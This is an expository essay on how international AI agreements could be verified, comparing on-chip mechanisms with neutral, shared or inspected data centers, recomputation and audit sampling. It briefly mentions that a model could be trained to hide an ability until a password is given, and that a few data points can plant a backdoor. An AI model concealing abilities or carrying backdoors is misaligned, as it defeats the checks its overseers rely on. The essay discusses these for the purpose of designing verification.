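# Shared and neutral-site data centers as an alternative to on-chip verification of AI agreements

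## What has to be verified, and the case for letting chips do it

Verification of AI agreements means checking whether states that have promised to limit artificial intelligence are keeping the promise. Some proposals put the check inside the AI chip, the specialized processor on which companies build and run AI models. Others rely on the site, meaning where the computing happens, who controls the building and who may go inside. Shared and neutral data centers take the second approach. A data center is a building full of networked computers, and a neutral one would lie outside the control of any single rival. No rival powers appear to run such a facility yet, so the debate draws on designs, calculations and the record of older arms control. People mostly turn to the site because they see problems with the chip, so the chip is the natural place to start.

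### What a limit would restrict

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers produce the weights through training, which means running data through a learning algorithm on thousands of chips at once. Using the finished model to answer questions or write code is called inference. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues name data, algorithms and computing hardware as the three inputs to training and inference, and judge hardware the easiest to govern. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, either. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and only the Dutch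 firm ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

An agreement could cap how many advanced chips a state owns or require it to declare where they are. It could also cap the size of any single training run, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. Or it could restrict kinds of use, for instance by banning certain training methods or requiring models to pass safety tests before deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works mainly with the FLOP cap, a measure that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order had already used as a rough sign of risk. It is rough because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a strict cap may become loose within a year.

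Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the cap then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. Counting a state's chips therefore shows the most computing it could have done, but not what the computing was for, since the same 10,000 chips could have spent those 290 days answering customers' questions. A checker needs to know what the chips were doing, or at least to account for enough of the chip-hours that the remainder could not contain a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

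The rest has to cover all sites together, because developers can split one training run among several data centers. A state that wanted to cheat might spread a large run across groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centers.

### Why states would want proof, and what proof costs them

In this field, the Prover is the state or company that must show it is complying with an agreement, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be both.

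Two rival governments might both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and still race because each fears the other is racing in secret. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can survive when the players meet repeatedly, but only if each can detect the other's cheating. Harack and colleagues find the same condition in the history of arms control. States spent decades on verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that regard AI as central to future military power are unlikely to share that doubt.

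*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game-theoretic model to estimate how good detection has to be. An agreement should hold if the other parties detect cheating soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less. This assumes that the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race, and that they value winning at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. On a simple reading of the model, in which staying in the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as staying in. The inputs are guesses, and deterring a government that values dominance at three times the status quo would require far faster detection. Still, the model makes it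 plausible that imperfect verification could be good enough.

States can learn some things without the Prover's cooperation. Satellites reveal large buildings and the power lines that feed them. Spies may discover more, but a government that publishes their evidence may expose its source. The same hardware can also do almost any computation, and a forbidden one looks much like a permitted one from outside, so verifying a limit on training requires the Prover's help.

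The more a Prover opens up to inspection, the more a rival learns that has nothing to do with the agreement. Scholars of arms control call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. AI is unusual because the secrets lie in the computation. An inspector who walks through a data center sees its layout, inventory and cabling, and Harack and colleagues doubt that this reveals much, though the exact location of military chips is sensitive. But a Verifier who read everything on a rival's chips to rule out a forbidden run would also obtain the rival's training methods and model weights.

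Two techniques ease the tradeoff. A cryptographic commitment is a short string that a one-way mathematical function produces from a piece of data, such as a file of weights or a training log. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string, or find different data that yields the same string. A Prover can hand over thousands of these strings as its work proceeds. Later the Verifier picks a few, the Prover discloses the data behind them, and the Verifier recomputes the strings to confirm that the data has not changed. The Prover can therefore support many claims while disclosing only a little of its data.

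The second technique, confidential computing, is a set of chip features that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator and let outsiders confirm which code is running. The chip uses a private key built into its hardware to sign a statement about its code, and the Verifier checks the signature. The Prover and Verifier can then run a program they have both read, using data that neither shows the other. Recent Nvidia chips already have these features. But anyone who extracts the key can forge the signed statements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would hold against every state-level attacker, and Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

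### The case for the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a feature inside an AI chip that reports, proves or restricts how the chip is used. One argument for such mechanisms is that only a few firms make frontier chips. If those firms adopted the same mechanism, nearly every new frontier chip would have it, along with a unique identity that an international registry could record.

A mechanism in the chip can also attest to what happens inside the computation, provided it has access to the chip's data and instructions. A tamper-detecting power meter or a network monitor can report how much energy a chip uses and how it communicates, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it cannot attest to the computation itself. The on-chip mechanism also works around the clock, whereas Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible for human inspectors to frequently examine all of the world's millions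 of AI chips.

Location is the simplest thing for a chip to prove. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Reuters cites Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that this would roughly identify the country a chip is in. The imprecision is partly an advantage for a treaty, because a general who would never disclose the address of a military data center might accept a check that reveals only its region.

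Licensing goes further by making a chip's permission to run at full capacity depend on compliance. The chip needs a valid signed permit, which expires after a set time. Intel has used a commercial version in some of its processors. To prevent a state from hoarding permits, the issuer can require the chip to sign a fresh string before each renewal, and a late request can trigger an inspection. Chips often fail, however, so a missed renewal by one chip is weak evidence of a violation. Some schemes need a live connection to the issuer, while others work offline and suit facilities that are kept off all networks. The Prover could even run the licensing system itself while the Verifier watches, which matters politically because few states would want their economies to depend on permits that a rival can withhold.

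The fullest design along these lines is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British government research agency, from an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple. They observe that a trusted third party could inspect everyone and report only whether each was complying, but that no such party exists among the great powers. FlexHEG would use hardware to do this job. Each AI chip, with its memory, would sit in a sealed enclosure beside a smaller guarantee processor, and all traffic in and out of the chip would pass through that processor. Although the check happens beside the AI chip, FlexHEG belongs with on-chip mechanisms because both sides must trust hardware at the level of the individual chip. The guarantee processor could encrypt data, sign statements about what the chip had done and combine them with statements from other devices.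 Thousands of such statements could yield a single claim, for example that a certain model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the true figure.

If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the secret keys, including the one that signs the claims. It could also blow large numbers of microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. A separate circuit would handle this response so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

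States could use FlexHEG for verification alone or also load rules into it. A chip could then stop an unlicensed training run from continuing above a cap, or release weights only in a form that other approved devices can decrypt. Changing the rules could require signatures from several governments. The guarantee processor could also block any chip that missed a regular firmware update, perhaps one every three months. Together these features would make it difficult even for a great power to leave the agreement quietly, although a state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by building chips without FlexHEG.

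Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip used to search software for security flaws cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. They also note that FlexHEG does not address undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers that a state hides from the agreement, so it would have to be supplemented by inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. Nobody has yet built a complete FlexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) classes FlexHEGs as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in the meantime.

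### Two difficulties, and the reply

Time is the more obvious difficulty. Manufacturers would have to design a new mechanism, build it into a new generation of chips and sell enough of them to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Harack and colleagues expect this to take several years, and possibly to need the active participation of competitors such as Nvidia and Huawei. Older chips would keep working in the meantime, even as their share of total capacity shrank. If total capacity doubled every year, chips from before the change would supply only an eighth of it after three years. But, breakdowns aside, there would be just as many of them, and they could still train any model they could train on the first day.

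The other difficulty, inspecting the chips themselves, is harder to solve by waiting. A leading-edge chip contains tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image all of them without damaging the chip. A laboratory can photograph each layer under a scanning microscope and strip it off to reach the next, but this destroys the chip and at best yields a map of it. No one can prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one does not show that another is clean. Watching the chips during manufacture would help, but TSMC and Nvidia owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their home governments would resist letting a rival's engineers watch.

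Random sampling solves part of this problem. Suppose a laboratory dismantles 300 randomly chosen chips and detects every hidden modification in them. If one chip in a hundred has been modified, the laboratory will find at least one modified chip about 95% of the time. If only one chip in a data center of 100,000 has been modified, the laboratory will find it 0.3% of the time. Sampling would therefore probably let the Verifier catch a Prover hiding a large training run, which would usually require modifying many chips. It gives the Prover less assurance against spying, because a single chip with a planted backdoor inside a secure cluster might be enough to expose large amounts of unencrypted data.

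Supporters of on-chip verification also think it could start without waiting for new chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a makeshift first version built mostly from existing parts: confidential computing, a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras in place of the sophisticated enclosure.

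To allow inspection, the guarantee processor's design would be published, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. It also keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. The most promising answer seems to be to reduce how much of the hardware anyone has to trust. Harack and colleagues point to a version of FlexHEG that leaves the AI chip itself outside the trusted boundary. The states would then have to agree only about a simpler companion part, which they might build together in an older kind of factory or make with features large enough to inspect without destroying it.

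These replies are strong, but they change the proposal. Seals, cameras and retrofitted parts all require people to enter the rival's data center, install equipment and return to check it. The faster versions of on-chip verification therefore depend on access to the site, and the versions that need little access are slow. Experts have not agreed on the prospects for either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware verification between states ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

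### On-chip proposals in late 2026

The closest legislation to an on-chip requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that reveals illegal diversion within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip or periodic audits at the customer's premises, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic audits give smugglers time to move the evidence, and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice.

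People now disagree less about whether the location signal would work than about whether they want it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Foster also plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, which would bring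 licensing, an idea from the research literature, before Congress.

In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three bills and describes the main one as a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell. In November, Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act among three candidates for the defense bill, whose final text was still to come.

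All of this concerns export control and falls well short of what a treaty would need. The mechanisms would show where a chip is, but not how many FLOP went into a model. They would help enforce one government's rules on chips from that country's companies. China's government and Nvidia both oppose location verification, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility that foreign buyers would come to distrust tracked chips and abandon American technology. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China also gives it more reason to rely on Huawei's chips, and Washington has no say in their design. An on-chip regime between the United States and China would require each to trust mechanisms in the other's chips, and current policy does little to prepare for that.

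Three arrangements aim to make verification rely more on the site and less on the chips. The smallest is a neutral data center, run by a third state or an international body and monitored by both Prover and Verifier, which would only check samples of work done elsewhere. Another leaves each state's data centers on its own soil and under its own control but opens them to agreed inspection and monitoring, possibly helped by devices on the network cables. The most ambitious would move frontier training into shared facilities under joint or international control.

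## The case for a small neutral data center used only for checking

A neutral data center would ease the tradeoff between transparency and security by letting machines test a state's real data, code and model weights without showing them to its rival. Harack and colleagues described a detailed version of the idea in July 2025. They also discuss neutral centers large enough for training, but a center that only checks samples could be small.

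### How one check would work

Suppose the Prover trains a model at home, on its own chips. Before training starts, both sides confirm what hardware the building contains and how it is wired. They also set up a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data should cross unnoticed. During training, the Prover's machines produce cryptographic commitments to the code, input data and outputs. The Verifier receives the commitments, and the Prover stores the full record.

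The commitments can come from the AI chips, through confidential computing, or from separate devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device, a gateway that fingerprints and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving a data center. The Prover would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The neutral center would be used to check whether the declared work was allowed, which the gateway design does not address.

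Later, the Verifier picks part of the record. The Prover encrypts it and sends it to the center by cable or, if the center has no outside connections, on a physical device, with the decryption key sent separately. The center's machines decrypt this part of the record and check it against the commitments the Verifier already holds.

The Verifier's tests then run on the record. Some of these tests have to stay secret, since a Prover who knew them could train a model to pass. The Prover, in turn, worries that a supposed test could be a program for copying its weights. With confidential computing, each side could read the other's code before it runs. If part of a test must stay hidden, the center can run the Prover's own checks on that part. Both sides learn only the verdict, and the center deletes the Prover's data.

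Harack and colleagues describe a stricter variant that locks a finished model until it passes the check. The Prover's machines would encrypt their outputs with two keys, one from each side, so the Prover could not use its new model until the Verifier released a key. Because training a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware time, the Prover would want to clear up any discrepancy quickly. The Verifier could also use the lock to stall a rival, so a cautious Prover would probably insist on a deadline.

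In the ordinary version, the two sides can negotiate how soon a check follows the work. The Verifier wants it soon, to shorten the time a violation could go unnoticed. The Prover may prefer to wait until its secrets matter less.

The scheme's main attraction is that the tests run on the real data and not on a proxy such as power use. The Prover also keeps control of its own data center. If network devices produce the commitments, confidential computing is strictly necessary only inside the neutral center, which would hold far fewer chips. In principle, the neutral center could be replaced by zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about data cryptographically without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues considered these proofs impractical at scale because they require so much computing.

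### Who would control the building

Each side would feel safest with the center on its own soil and would object to having it on the other's, because both would be sending in sensitive material. The Prover would send its weights and training methods, and the Verifier would send tests that may have cost a lot to develop and that lose much of their value once the Prover knows them.

Harack and colleagues propose combining joint control with a neutral host, a country that is not closely aligned with either side. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless Prover and Verifier both agreed. They think construction could start right away, and they prefer a new building because inspectors would have to examine every inch of an old one.

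Each side might also keep the right to erase, or even destroy, every device in the building that can store data, without asking the other. This would protect the data if someone attacked the center or the host seized it. A wipe should do little lasting harm to verification, because the same check can be run again with the records the Prover keeps at home and the commitments the Verifier holds. The treaty would need to treat a wiped check as unfinished, though, or a Prover could use this right to avoid a bad verdict.

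Several centers in different countries could each check a disputed result independently. No single host could then extract concessions by threatening to close its center, although Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting one would bring much power. But the parties would have more buildings to secure, and a thief would need to get into only one.

A center used only for checking might not need any outside connection. Going without one would remove an obvious route for theft, but it would also complicate monitoring. If the cameras and sensors inside also have no outside connection, each side needs some other way to know that nobody has tampered with them. In a center with outside connections, the two sides could agree on a few outgoing channels and watch those closely.

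### When people would look at the data

Automated tests will sometimes give ambiguous results, and some rules have no good test yet. In these cases, Harack and colleagues would consider bringing in human assessors. An assessor could fill in while the tests are being developed, look for weaknesses in the tests' results, or settle a challenge from the Verifier that software cannot resolve.

The two sides cannot erase a human assessor's memory as they can a computer's. The Prover would therefore have to approve what each assessor sees, and the assessor would send out one bit per judgment, compliant or not. The signal could be as simple as a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building. Afterwards the assessor might face a multi-year ban on working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work for years in an isolated place that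 the Prover has checked. Harack and colleagues think this unworkable in most situations but possibly worth it to save an important agreement.

There is some precedent for using human assessors, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code under tight physical controls. But people can read source code, whereas training datasets and large models run from gigabytes to petabytes, and a person would probably not notice much in them that the software had missed. Assessors make more sense for small items, such as a state's plan for running a model, and for rare disputes.

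### Running part of the work again

Matching commitments show that the Prover submitted the record it committed to, but the record could still be false. A Prover might commit to an innocent training log while its chips did something else. Recomputation tests for this by rerunning part of the declared work and checking whether it gives the declared result.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking training runs in a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The firmware on each of the Prover's AI chips occasionally fingerprints the weights in the chip's memory at a random moment. The Prover keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the settings, the data in order and periodic copies of the weights, called checkpoints, but gives the Verifier only commitments to these. Later, the trusted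 cluster loads one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training on the declared data and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.

Repeating only some stretches of the training saves computing, because repeating all of it would take as much as the original run. The technique comes from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. It is harder to apply to a treaty than to an ownership dispute, because a state that cheats has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the forbidden run. Researchers have already found fakes that pass the original proof-of-learning checks.

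A Prover could try a crude fake, such as claiming that its trained weights were the random starting weights for a new run. It could also report one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights that a known procedure generates from a short seed, so that the Verifier can check them.

An agreement could also require the Prover to commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot yet know what weights will result. This is difficult to extend to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts and much of the data does not exist in advance. The Verifier can also keep some of its detection methods secret, so that a cheating Prover does not know every test a fake must pass.

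These measures would make cheating riskier, but nobody has shown that they make it infeasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, lists open problems that include detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs and building small trusted clusters.

Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order". All parties must be confident that the center will not leak the work it repeats, even though the likely attackers are governments with ample resources. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centers among the things that need early development. Recomputation also confirms only some of the Prover's chip-hours, and the Prover still has to explain the rest.

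### Exact repetition

Honest recomputation often gives a slightly different answer from the original. Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. In a training run, the order of additions can depend on the chip, the software and the way developers divide the work among chips, and small differences grow over many steps.

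Shavit's check therefore has to accept any result within some tolerance, which leaves room to cheat. Harack and colleagues mention that a Prover might hide data in the last digits of its outputs, where a Verifier would expect noise. A tolerance can also lead to false alarms. If the test wrongly failed one honest sample in a thousand, 10,000 audits would produce about ten false accusations.

Exact repetition would solve both problems, and it became much more practical in 2026. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can replay any training step and match it to the last bit. The replay works on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple's chips because Gensyn's software makes them all add in the same order and round the same way. But training ran about five times slower than with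 standard optimized software, and a state seems very unlikely to accept that for all its frontier training.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra computing time needed to get identical results from different chips when training in a 4-bit number format. Products of such short numbers can often be added without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The software identifies many of these cases with little computation and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest. In 200-step training runs of a model with about 8 billion parameters, AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical results, and changing how the work was divided among the AMD chips made no difference. Across three models, each step took 12% to 61% longer than ordinary 4-bit training at the larger input sizes. The tests were short runs of small models and did not include Huawei's chips,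 which a US-Chinese agreement would have to cover.

Repeating a run on an identical setup can add much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training system. *DASH* (2026) reports a throughput loss of up to 37.9% when developers turn on exact repeatability, but presents a scheduling method that recovers part of it. A small neutral center, however, cannot copy the layout of a 10,000-chip cluster. The Prover must either accept extra overhead to produce results that do not depend on the layout, or also record the traffic between groups of chips so that the center can replay one group's share by itself.

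Shavit thought the parties might need a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip. If chips from different makers gave identical results, the center could also run the same sample on two of them, and tampering with the results on one would show up as a mismatch.

Work on reproducing inference is further along. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs whenever the chip model, software, number format and division of work stayed the same, except for some models whose weights were stored as integers. Outputs can also be made independent of how many requests a chip handles at once, but this lowers throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 with a throughput loss of roughly 60%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, then reduced the loss to about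 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

Developers have commercial reasons to want some of these checking tools anyway. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, University of Michigan and ByteDance) uses bit-for-bit comparison to find faults that silently corrupt large training runs. A treaty could build on such tools, although a company looking for bugs does not need to replay its work on hardware that a rival trusts.

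### How many audits would be enough

The center can be small because the Verifier needs to audit only a small random sample of the computing. Suppose a year's computing is divided into equal slices, and a fraction *p* of them contain a violation. If the Verifier audits *n* slices at random, the chance that every one is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if all *n* audits are clean, the Verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the slices contain a violation. That limit is about 1% after 300 clean audits, as with the 300 dismantled chips, and about 0.03% after 10,000, however large the data center is.

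A small percentage of a large group of chips' output can still be a lot of computing. In a year, 100,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One percent of that is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the figure Shavit gives for training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. With 10,000 clean audits, the amount that could escape notice falls to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one and a half times the figure for GPT-3.

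Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. If the treaty forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden run of that size would take up more than 6% of the year's computing, and 46 clean audits would rule it out with 95% confidence. A state with 10 million such chips does a hundred times as much computing, so the same run would be a hundred times harder to find, and the Verifier would need about 4,700 audits. That still seems manageable. If each audit replayed one minute of everything the 100,000 chips did, and the center's chips were equally fast and efficient, 57 of them could do 300 audits in a year, and about 1,900 could do 10,000.

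Shavit did a related calculation for inspecting the chips themselves. If a run needs *H* FLOP over *T* days and each chip performs *a* FLOP a day, the run occupies *H*/(*aT*) chips. A chip drawn at random from a stock of *C* took part with probability *H*/(*aTC*), but inspecting it detects the run only if the chip also fingerprinted its weights during the run. With 100,000 chips of about twice the speed assumed above, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require 771 inspections a year. The 90% chance applies only to runs that reach twice the permitted size, because a fingerprint taken before a run crosses the cap doesn't show a violation.

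All the audit figures assume a random sample, so the Verifier has to choose the slices after the Prover has committed to them, by a method that the Prover can neither predict nor veto. If a government withholds its military work, the limit applies only to the rest of its work.

They also assume that an audit detects any violation in the work it checks. If it detects only half of them, the Verifier needs twice as many audits, and if a fake always passes, no number of audits will help. A slice of a forbidden run can replay perfectly and look harmless unless the Verifier can trace it back to the start of the run. Sampling also limits only the amount of cheating, and a small amount can still be important. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, and a few hundred random audits would very probably miss them.

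Finally, the records have to be complete. The sample will contain no slices from a hidden data center or from a declared chip whose traffic bypasses the recording devices. Checks at the neutral center cannot detect either problem on their own, so someone still has to inspect the data centers where the work takes place.

### What the center could not check

A test at the center is a program that runs on digital records, so the parties have to express every rule as a check on those records. The program can be elaborate and might use an AI system to read text or watch video. But compliance with a ban on using AI for some military purpose may depend on what people do with a model's answers outside the data center, which the records may not show. Even for rules about the models themselves, Harack and colleagues think the available tests would have to improve enormously before states could rely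 on them for high-stakes agreements. A developer might, for instance, train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password.

Work that uses the internet is another problem, because an AI system that browses websites or operates outside software can send and receive data as part of its normal work. Harack and colleagues say this may create verification problems nobody can resolve. This gap is serious because AI tools were already using the internet extensively when Harack and colleagues wrote. An agreement could restrict large training runs to sealed facilities, but it could hardly do the same for all commercial use.

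The most basic obstacle is security. Harack and colleagues write that the main technical barriers to building a neutral center are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that letting two rivals inspect the building would make these problems harder to solve. They regard the center's feasibility as a major open question for the whole field, since several of their verification schemes depend on it. A center that only checks would be easier to protect than a large commercial data center because it would have few chips, no customers and perhaps no outside connection, and would hold each sample only until the check was over. But a sample may include a model's full weights, so a single theft could still give a rival the model.

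## The case for inspecting data centers where they stand

Since inspectors have to visit the Prover's data centers even when a neutral center audits the samples, the two sides could try to do all the verification there. Each state would gather its chips into declared sites on its own soil and let its rival watch them, so no third country would have to host a facility. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if inspectors can get into the data centers.

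### Two plans for gathering the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligent AI until it can be made safe, has published a full draft treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is low, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who could examine the code and data but not take any data away.

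The treaty would let people keep groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group that shares a building or a fast network would have to be in a declared facility. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their owner could easily do a small run in secret but would struggle to do a forbidden one.

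This allowance would become less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in two years what 144 chips do now. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Inspecting buildings is a poor way to verify compliance with that restriction, and Scher and colleagues would instead rely mostly on whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers.

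Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters and submit a register listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would stop a state from hiding chips after reporting them as broken.

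None of this requires governments to own the chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small clusters, the treaty would depend on domestic police, sales records and reporting laws, with foreign inspectors watching the search. This is a weakness, because the state doing the searching has a motive to miss something. But Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks could replace the search, since the owner of a hidden chip could decline to update its firmware.

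A more recent plan would let frontier training continue. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes it this way in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

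Plan A would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to inspect the other's whitesites, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went to whitesites too. Governments would trace existing chips through the size and power use of large data centers and the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. He also says the equipment for monitoring the whitesites would take one to two years to get ready.

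Plan A still includes on-chip mechanisms in its later stages. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time. The MIRI draft also lists remote deactivation among the methods its technical body could adopt. In both plans, inspection lets an agreement start before anyone has trustworthy chips. But a state that accepted the later stages would have to trust a feature that lets a rival switch off its AI industry.

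### Counts, cameras and gates

Inspectors would start by counting what is in the building, comparing it with the register, and checking serial numbers on a random sample of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking such samples from the factory until the chips are destroyed, using cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. These checks would not show what the chips had been used for.

Cameras and seals keep the count valid between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. In a data center, a camera could show that nobody had removed a server or run an extra cable out of the building, but it couldn't distinguish a rack used to train a forbidden model from one used to answer customers' questions. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about what the chips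 are doing, the owner must turn them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off.

Another option is to limit the bandwidth between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much more communication between chips than inference does, so slow network cables could leave chips able to run a model but not to train a large one. However, *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on data center verification, describes newer methods in which separate groups of chips train mostly on their own and exchange results occasionally, which reduces the communication needed between data centers by orders of magnitude. A bandwidth limit that prevents large training runs today might therefore not prevent them in a few years.

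Inspectors could also watch what leaves the building, and arms control offers a close precedent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned most American and Soviet missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia that had produced these missiles, to make sure it no longer shipped them. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not go inside the trucks or the factories. The treaty allowed these inspections for thirteen years after it took effect in 1988. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk for about two decades because the later START treaty also provided for monitoring there.

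This shows that bitter rivals can accept foreign inspectors at the gate of a sensitive weapons plant for many years, at least when both sides are inspected in the same way and the inspectors learn very little beyond what they came to check. Supporters of inspected data centers want to repeat the arrangement, but a data center differs from a missile factory in several important ways.

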